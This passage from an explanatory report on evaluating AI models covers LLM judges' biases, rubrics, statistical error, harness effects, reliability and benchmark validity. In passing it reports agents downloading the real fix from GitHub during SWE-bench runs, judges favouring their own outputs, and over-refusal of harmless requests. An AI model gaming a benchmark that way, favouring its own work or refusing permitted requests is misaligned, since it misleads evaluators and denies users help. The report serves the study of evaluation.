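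Chiang and colleagues also expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts may not resemble those of a business. Critics of the site have raised other problems, including the private testing of many variants described in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). For the café owner, though, the main problem is that a voter who hasn't read the lease can't know that answer A left out a deadline.

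### LLM judges

An LLM judge can compare thousands of answers overnight. The tester gives it the question, two answers and a list of criteria, such as accuracy and helpfulness, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict. A careful tester then repeats the request with the answers swapped, and counts a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first, the tester records a tie, although 62% of the voters preferred answer A.

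Lianmin Zheng and colleagues popularised using a language model as a judge in their 2023 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. But GPT-4 kept the same verdict only about two-thirds of the time when the two answers were swapped, and GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred a longer answer more than 90% of the time when the extra length was only repetition. GPT-4 and Claude also seemed to favour their own answers, but the evidence was too limited to be sure.

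Judges have changed since then. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested two older judges and five from 2026 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. They sent each original prompt twice to see how often a judge's verdict changed when the prompt did not, then sent versions with an irrelevant change. They measured bias as the share of verdicts reversed by the irrelevant change minus the share reversed by repetition alone.

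Swapping the order of the answers reversed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older judges, but at most 6% for any of the 2026 judges. GPT-3.5 preferred padded answers, but all five newer judges marked them down, so they often rejected the better answer when it was padded. Emotional tone and invented citations still swayed the newer judges, though marking an answer down for invented citations may sometimes have been sensible. Altogether, the changes cut the newer judges' accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84% on pairs where both answers were correct and one was clearer.

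These results don't apply to every kind of judge. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images as well as text, and found that length affected them even more than order did. Some strongly favoured the longer answer. Testers who choose a judge because position bias has nearly disappeared elsewhere should still run each comparison in both orders, since this only doubles a small cost.

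A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure, and Lukassen and colleagues did not test it. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to give their own outputs higher scores, but *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own text because it is better. One way to separate bias from quality is to use questions with checkable answers and count how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that found judges also favoured models from their own family, even when they marked against a rubric.

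A panel of judges from different companies should reduce favouritism, but it can't remove errors the judges share. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which are cheaper programs that return a probability for each verdict instead of writing text. Largely the same prompts misled these programs and the 2026 LLM judges, with a correlation of 0.95, so agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it appears.

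The main argument for LLM judges is their low cost. The five newer judges cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons. The Berkeley students would have needed 50 to 83 hours to make that many, at three to five minutes each. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out over 1,000 comparisons, so a judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank two models correctly. But a consistent bias doesn't cancel out. If a judge marks down a model's normal style, that model will lose points on every question.

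### Expert rubrics

A rubric divides one overall judgment into many smaller ones. An expert reads the task and lists what a good answer should contain, with each item specific enough for someone else to mark as met or not met. "Gives the 28-day deadline" is a better item than "Explains the tenant's position well", because two markers could easily disagree about the second. The expert then assigns points by importance, sometimes with negative points for harmful statements. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote items worth between −10 and +10 points for 5,000 conversations about health. Another expert or an LLM judge marks each item, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

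A property lawyer might write this rubric for the café owner's question:

| Item | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the six-month notice period | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gives the 28-day deadline | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains the next steps in plain language | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mentions the compensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cites the relevant clauses | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 13 (65%) | 16 (80%) |

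The voters preferred answer A, the LLM judge produced a tie, and the rubric puts answer B ahead.

Answer A scores 65% but omits the deadline, so if the café owner relies on it, she will miss the deadline and lose her compensation. Another answer could also score 65% by getting everything right except the next steps and the compensation, which a lawyer could add in a few minutes. The two answers get the same score because the rubric adds up points, which lets several minor merits make up for a fatal omission. The rubric's author can prevent this by making some items compulsory, such as the deadline, so that an answer missing any of them fails whatever else it contains.

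The same average score can come from different sets of answers. A model that averages 65% over 100 tasks may have produced 100 answers that all need repair, or 65 perfect answers and 35 worthless ones. A buyer would therefore learn more from the share of answers that met every essential item.

The weights are also a matter of judgement. If the lawyer had given 2 points for the deadline and 7 for the next steps, answer A would have scored 80% and answer B 65%. Because a rubric lists its weights, a firm that disagrees with them can change them and recalculate the scores, which it can't do with a stranger's vote. A rubric also shows the developer what went wrong. Its main weakness is that it gives no credit for anything its author didn't foresee, such as a reply pointing out that the landlord's notice is invalid because it has the wrong date.

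### Blind comparison by experts

Experts can notice such things if they compare whole pieces of work instead of marking individual items. The tester gives them two responses to the same task, with the names removed and the order shuffled, and asks which one they would rather use. If one response comes from a human professional, the result shows how the model compares with a professional, which a comparison between two models can't show. Blinding is rarely perfect, since an expert may recognise a model's habits of phrasing, and comparing long reports is slow. The result also shows only which response was better, so the tester has to ask separately whether it was good enough.

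Experts also disagree. In GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from real occupations, they agreed with one another about 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, but some reflects differences in what people need. Suppose three lawyers compare the replies to the café owner. Two choose answer B because it gives the deadline. The third already knows the deadline and can add it in one sentence, so she chooses answer A, which saves her from writing the rest.

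## How much does a score depend on chance and on how the test was run?

The invented legal model would probably not have scored exactly 92% again if its developer had drawn another 1,000 questions from the same sources. It might also have scored differently on the original questions in another harness, or with more time to reason. A formula gives the likely size of the error from drawing a particular set of questions, but testers can only find the effect of the test conditions by changing them one at a time.

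### The margin of error on a pass rate

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, and each answer counts as 1 or 0. The average is p. A right answer is 1 − p above the average and a wrong one is p below it, so the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent answers add up, so the number of correct answers out of n has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get the pass rate divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error:

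standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin of error is 3.5 points either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the margin would take 2,000 tasks.

The legal model scored 92% on 1,000 questions, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. It scored 60% on applying rules to a client's facts, which is the law firm's main work, but that score came from only 50 questions. Its margin of error is nearly 14 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

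In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical pool. The margin of error then covers chance in which questions were drawn as well as chance in the answers. Asking each question several times reduces only the second kind. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question four times halves the score's variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of it. The margin of error also doesn't account for a skewed pool. If the pool contains no Scots law, adding a thousand questions from it will make the score more precise but no more relevant to a Scottish law firm.

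### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 77% on the same 500 questions. Someone who has only the two scores must combine their standard errors, which gives a margin of error of 5.1 points on the 3-point difference, so A's lead could easily be due to chance.

Someone who has the individual answers can do better:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
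| A right | 370 | 30 |
| A wrong | 15 | 85 |

Each question scores +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 if both models got the same result, as they did on 455 questions. The average is 15/500 = 0.03, and the variance is 45/500 − 0.03² = 0.089. The standard error of the difference is √(0.089 / 500) = 0.013, so the margin shrinks to 2.6 points and A's lead is probably real. Pairing helps because models tend to get the same questions right or wrong. Even so, Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a true 3-point difference four times out of five.

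Related questions widen the margin of error. If ten questions are about the same lease and the model misreads the lease, it may get all ten wrong, so they provide less evidence than ten questions about ten leases. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error for an Anthropic model tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

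### Running the same agent again

Agents add another source of variation, because small differences early in a long task can lead to larger ones later. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. Each setup's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing changed between runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help, because the hardware and software that run a model also introduce small differences. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agent then tried different solutions.

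This variation is smaller than the standard error because every run used the same tasks. For the model Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5%, the formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A developer who claims that a new version does better on these 500 tasks has to rule out rerun variation, and also has to allow for the choice of tasks if the claim is about fixing software in general. A gain of two or three points from a single run may be too small to support either claim.

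*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, found the most variation on tasks that involve several applications. On one expense claim, an Opus model and a Qwen model each scored 0.80 in their best run, but the Qwen model could not repeat that score.

### Prompt wording and answer format

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Some models did noticeably worse with the paraphrases, while others barely changed. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data, though one might expect those changes to be harder to handle.

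Instructions about how to answer can also lower scores. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, searched the logs of agents on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. The benchmark's instructions were not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer after finding the right information because it was uncertain that the information was sufficient. The benchmark's instructions were also to return a blank if nothing was found, while the harness's were to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some agents therefore explained in the answer field why they were not answering, which lowered their scores.

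### Changing the harness

The same model can get very different scores in different harnesses. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. The 63.5% that Bjarnason and colleagues reported for Devstral-2 came from a minimal harness they wrote themselves. In another harness, the model scored 34.9%.

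A harness built for one kind of task usually does better than a general one. Kapoor and colleagues compared the two kinds by running the same 2025 models in each. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

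*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 39.2 points higher. The harness could also change which model scored higher. GLM-5.3 beat Kimi-K3 by 8.7 points in Claude Code but lost to it by 3.4 in Nanobot. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that the ranking of models could depend on the harness.

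Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, though, and comparing the best and worst of seven results exaggerates the difference between harnesses. If rerunning one harness gave scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst of seven identical harnesses would still differ by about 4 points on average. Chance could therefore explain much of a 5-point gap, but only a small part of a 39-point gap.

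Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added the missing control by rerunning the same harness. They put seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did running the same harness again. Switching the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. These are the results for two of the models, with repeated runs separated by commas:

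| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, tasks solved out of 45 | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, cost per attempt (yuan) | 1.81, 2.09 | 0.97, 1.06 | 0.56, 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, tasks solved out of 45 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, cost per attempt (dollars) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task when run in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the number of tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the choice between the two tools hardly affected the cost.

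Liu and Han found real effects on scores only in particular pairings of model and agent software. On the larger set of easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. This is likely because OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. Nearly every attempt that ended that way failed. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

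The large gaps in other studies probably come mostly from poor fits like this between a model, a harness and a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. When mature harnesses are properly connected, the choice of harness seems to affect cost more than score. The evidence for this comes mainly from software repair, since Liu and Han tested other kinds of work (spreadsheets and data analysis) with only one main model.

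### Tools, attempts and reasoning

Removing an agent's tools can have little effect on its score. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks. Internet access mattered far more. In early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the real fix from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the agents' web access.

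Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, as pass@k does, can raise a score a lot. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts.

Developers also let users set how much a model reasons before answering, and more reasoning helps some models more than others. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models at several settings on questions that most people find easy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 79.3% at its low setting, where its reasoning averaged 32 tokens, and 91.7% at its maximum setting, where it averaged 6,340. Gemini 4 Neon scored 97% at both its low and highest settings, although it used 787 tokens at the first and 9,852 at the second. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests of older models, more reasoning did not improve accuracy in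 21 of 36 comparisons.

### Why a score needs its cost and time

A tester can often raise a score by spending more on longer reasoning, extra attempts or a more elaborate harness, so two scores are hard to compare unless the reader knows what each cost. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. On a test of web browsing, one combination of model and harness cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points. Both the model and the harness differed, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference in cost.

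Whether a higher score is worth a higher price depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of tasks at $2.00 each, and model B on 76% at $0.25. If repairing a failed task costs R dollars, the average cost of a finished task is 2.00 + 0.20R with A and 0.25 + 0.24R with B. B is cheaper unless a repair costs more than about $44. A repair by a lawyer would probably cost more than that, but correcting a product description probably would not.

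Prices also change quickly. For example, OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release. Reporting the number of tokens as well lets readers recalculate the cost at current prices.

Time matters separately, since an analyst can wait twenty minutes for an answer but a customer on the phone can't. It is harder to measure fairly. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of tests in parallel and warned that providers' usage limits might have slowed the tests in ways ordinary users would not experience.

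### Average success and repeated success

If a model succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

That figure is right for eight different tasks drawn at random. It is usually too low for eight attempts at the same task, because tasks differ in difficulty and a first success suggests the model can do that task. Suppose a model always solves 80% of tasks and solves the other 20% half the time. Its average is 90%, but it solves about 80% of tasks eight times in a row. Devstral-2 solved 49.1% of tasks on all five attempts. If the attempts had been independent, each with its average success rate of 63.5%, it would have done so on about 10% of tasks (0.635⁵).

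The steps within one long job are not independent either. An agent that opens the wrong version of a lease at the start will get every later step wrong unless it detects and corrects the mistake.

Failures that follow a pattern are easier to work around than random ones. If a model fails only on scanned documents, a firm can send those to a person instead of checking every answer.

### Humanity's First Exam

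Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed their benchmark to measure repeated success. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as names or the layout of a picture. For example, one question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The researchers used these answers to estimate the probability that a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 out of 16.

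| Model | One try | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which required all 16 answers to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind on the stricter measure. Much of the wider gap arises because a model with a small error rate is more likely to make at least one mistake in 16 answers than in one. But the gap widened less than it would have if the answers were independent. In that case, GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed about 70% of the families instead of 92%.

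The stricter measure counts both consistent and inconsistent failures. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Mistakes in reading pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to reduce them. Between its low and high reasoning settings, Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55% to 98% on the stricter measure for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% for visual questions.

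The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the results don't measure how often models fail on everyday requests. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, but each person answered a question only once. Nobody has measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

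### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at reliability in agents, using ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They defined twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How well success holds up after tool failures, changes in data format, and rewording of the instructions |
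| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures, plus a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

To measure how consistent an agent's outcomes were, the researchers ran each task five times, calculated the share of runs that succeeded (p), and averaged (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. An agent that fails every run therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

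Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research tasks from GAIA and customer service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved, while consistency of outcome stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

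These findings come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness. One of the benchmarks was cut to 26 tasks after other researchers found errors in the rest. The overall score averages measures of different things, and an agent loses points for taking its steps in a different order even when the result is right. A bank that has to audit every step may care about that, but most users probably won't. The authors accept that the weighting is a choice and recommend looking at the separate measures. They also argue that the reliability required should depend on supervision, since an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable where nobody does.

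More recent models may be doing better. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 50% of families on all 16 answers, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 74%. Part of that gain comes from higher accuracy on a single try, which rose from 86% to 93%. The questions are also short, so these results don't measure whether an agent can perform consistently on a long task.

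## Do the test tasks represent the abilities and work they are meant to measure?

A benchmark can give the same result every time and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists introduced the term for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, is a convenient example. A problem of this kind might ask how many rolls a baker has left after filling three trays of twelve and selling twenty. The model works out the answer, 16, and a program checks for an exact match. Researchers cite the resulting score as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several kinds of evidence that would support such a claim:

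| Part of construct validity | What it requires | What it would mean for GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | The test looks like a plausible measure of the ability | The problems visibly take several steps to solve |
| Content validity | The tasks cover every important aspect of the ability | Basic arithmetic covers school sums but little of mathematics |
| Ecological validity | The tasks resemble the settings where people use the ability | Real questions about money often arrive with a figure missing |
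| Predictive validity | Scores predict results outside the test | High scorers would make better maths tutors |
| Convergent validity | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Other maths tests would rank models in a similar order |
| Discriminant validity | Scores agree less with tests of different abilities | A reading test would rank models in a different order |

A test can be valid for one claim but not for another. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school maths, but they want a clearer argument from anyone who cites it as evidence of logical reasoning.

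### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out those that did not seem to introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. A group of 29 experts read these and kept 445. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed set of questions about how its authors defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

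About 22% of the papers did not define the ability they set out to measure. Of those that did, 48% used a contested definition, for example of "harmlessness". That leaves about 41% of all the papers with a widely accepted definition.

Twelve percent of the benchmarks took all their tasks from readily available data, and another 27% took some of them that way. This is called convenience sampling, and the contract questions in the invented legal benchmark are an example. Material made for another purpose can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, a mathematics exam that some benchmarks reuse, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers.

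Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers gave a margin of error or used a statistical test to compare models. Just over half offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

Some of these percentages are rough. Two experts read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether a definition is "contested" probably depends a good deal on the reader. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it may not describe the newer tests of professional work.

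Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and use GSM8K to show how a designer might follow them:

1. Define the ability. GSM8K's designers did, but they also wrote that the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and they did not measure the two separately.
2. Measure only that ability. A slip in multiplication can hide sound reasoning. The designers gave their own model a calculator, but other testers may not, so it would be better to let models answer with an expression that the grader works out.
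3. Choose representative tasks. The writers of GSM8K worked from varied starting prompts. Rewording some questions would also have shown whether models depend on the phrasing.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data. GSM8K's designers wrote new problems and avoided this difficulty.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some questions secret. GSM8K has no secret set.
6. Use statistics to compare models. The designers ran models several times and reported how much the results varied.
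7. Analyse the errors. The designers did not, though later researchers did.
8. Justify the claim of validity. The designers explained how GSM8K improved on earlier maths datasets, but not how maths problems relate to reasoning in general.

### Do differently named benchmarks measure different abilities?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test convergent and discriminant validity. They reasoned that two tests of the same ability should rank the models in a similar order (convergent validity), and that tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on answer format.

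Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as they did with other tests of reasoning. For predicting whether a model would get a particular question right, a single ability estimate covering both a reasoning test and a knowledge test worked almost as well as a separate estimate for each.

Reasoning and knowledge scores can rise together even if the two abilities are different. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, larger models tend to do better at most things, and the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out this general ability. Still, a buyer who sees a model near the top of both a reasoning and a knowledge leaderboard should not treat the two rankings as independent evidence.

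Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are said to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question about who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other tests of bias. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so an improvement may reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

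How a benchmark is graded can also affect how it ranks models. In a set of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Benchmarks graded by an LLM tended to rank models similarly regardless of subject.

Results from safety tests with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all, perhaps because a label like "bias" covers several things. Tests of over-refusal were one clear success. Researchers designed them to catch models that turn down harmless requests, which tests of refusal could not do. The two kinds of test ranked models in nearly opposite orders, as one would expect if more cautious models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

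### Which jobs the tasks come from

A designer can test a model on parts of a job instead of measuring a general ability. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, compares 29 benchmarks of this kind with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. One of the 22 tasks O*NET lists for lawyers is drawing up and checking legal documents such as wills and leases.

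An LLM judge matched every benchmark prompt to the O*NET tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. The 29 benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or 5%. Only 208 occupations have even one covered task, and six of the 22 job families have no covered tasks.

| Job family | Occupations with at least one covered task |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 |
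| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

The lawyers' task would count as covered, including leases, even if all five prompts were about wills. Five prompts are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a model got three of them right, its 60% score would have a margin of error of more than 40 points.

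The benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks from occupations with a large total wage bill. They cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries or court clerks, although AI could affect all three occupations to a similar degree. A law firm will therefore find much less evidence about filing and scheduling than about drafting.

Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. That figure includes the hours of roofers and cooks, whose manual work no one expects a language model to do. It also depends on a language model's estimates of how long each task takes, and on a list of benchmarks that excludes saturated tests and limits how many benchmarks each job family can have. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is, and calls the results provisional.

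Mercor also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells evaluations and training data to AI labs and other companies, and gaps in existing tests give it more to sell. Its chief executive, Foody, announced $750 million of new funding for the business in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026).

Academic researchers have found a similar imbalance, however. According to *AI Agents for Human Work*, benchmarks for agents focus on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of the same research, reports that US employers pay $869.8 billion a year to office and administrative staff and $563.6 billion to computing and mathematical staff. It also reports that the benchmarks together cover 56.5% of work activities, far more than Mercor's 5% of tasks, but much of the difference probably comes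 from counting work activities instead of tasks. O*NET's work activities are broad categories that many occupations share, so a few benchmarks can include tasks from many of them.

O*NET is itself incomplete. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes TaskNet, a Stanford project in which researchers interviewed 132 people in six occupations about their daily work. They combined 2,726 reported tasks into 202 statements, 79 of which had no counterpart in O*NET. The researchers also checked both lists against reports from workers whose accounts they had not used to build TaskNet. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks in those reports, and O*NET covered 79%.

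The interviews also missed some tasks. TaskNet matched only 75% of the tasks that O*NET lists for the six occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026). A test based on either list will leave out some real work, and six occupations are too few to tell how much is missing in other occupations.

### What people ask models to do

Test designers can also choose tasks from usage data. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises a 2025 OpenAI study of more than a million conversations. People asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked the model to perform a task in 40%, and expressed themselves in 11%. Task requests made up 56% of messages about work. These figures come from consumer accounts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), which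 also covers only consumer plans, warns that leaving out business and education products understates those uses.

The mix of uses also changes over time. On Claude.ai, coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) attributes this partly to winter holidays and partly to an influx of casual users. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which uses continuous sampling, shows that personal requests spike at weekends and recipe requests peak at around 6 p.m. A benchmark based on one week's usage could therefore fail to represent usage at other times.

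People already use models for many tasks that have no benchmark. By early 2026, about 49% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks represented in Claude usage, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. On Mercor's map, 23% of occupations have a single task with five benchmark prompts. The gap is wide, though the two figures count different things.

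University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* compares uses with benchmarks more directly. The researchers took the 100 most common tasks in a set of over four million Claude prompts, drew on a survey of 18,000 Danish workers, and sorted the tasks into six capabilities:

| Capability | Example | Closest benchmark in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | Finding out why code won't run | WebDev Arena |
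| Reviewing work | Checking a report's tone and clarity | None |
| Generation | Writing a product description | Chatbot Arena's creative writing category |
| Summarisation | Reducing an article to three points | Facts-Grounding |
| Information retrieval | Looking up who wrote *Macbeth* | SimpleQA |
| Data structuring | Converting references to another style | None |

Reviewing work was the second most common capability, at 58.9%, behind technical assistance at 65.1%, though one task could count under several capabilities. The lack of a test for reviewing work is a more serious gap than the lack of one for data structuring, which came up less often. Benchmarks released since May 2025 may have filled part of the gap. Claude's popularity with programmers probably inflates the figure for technical assistance.

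The Sydney researchers also argue that few people ask an assistant to solve school maths problems, but the coursework figures suggest that this is overstated. Roughly one ChatGPT message in ten involves tutoring, so a test like GSM8K resembles something people do, although a good tutor also has to explain the answer.

The most common uses of a model are not always the most important ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 sessions, in which data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. Scientists, however, ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. People may be using models for work that models already do well. If so, a benchmark based on their requests would contain little of the work for which they most need a better model.

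### Languages, long conversations and messy files

Many people use ChatGPT in languages other than English, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* charts every main language with at least a million active users in June 2026. Research on validity has not kept up with this use. Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks that did not use English or Latin characters, because including them would have limited which models they could test. Their results therefore can't show whether a reasoning test in Arabic would rank models in the same order as one in English. Translating existing tests helps only partly. For example, a Hindi version of GSM8K would test arithmetic in Hindi, but not whether a model understands an Indian lease.

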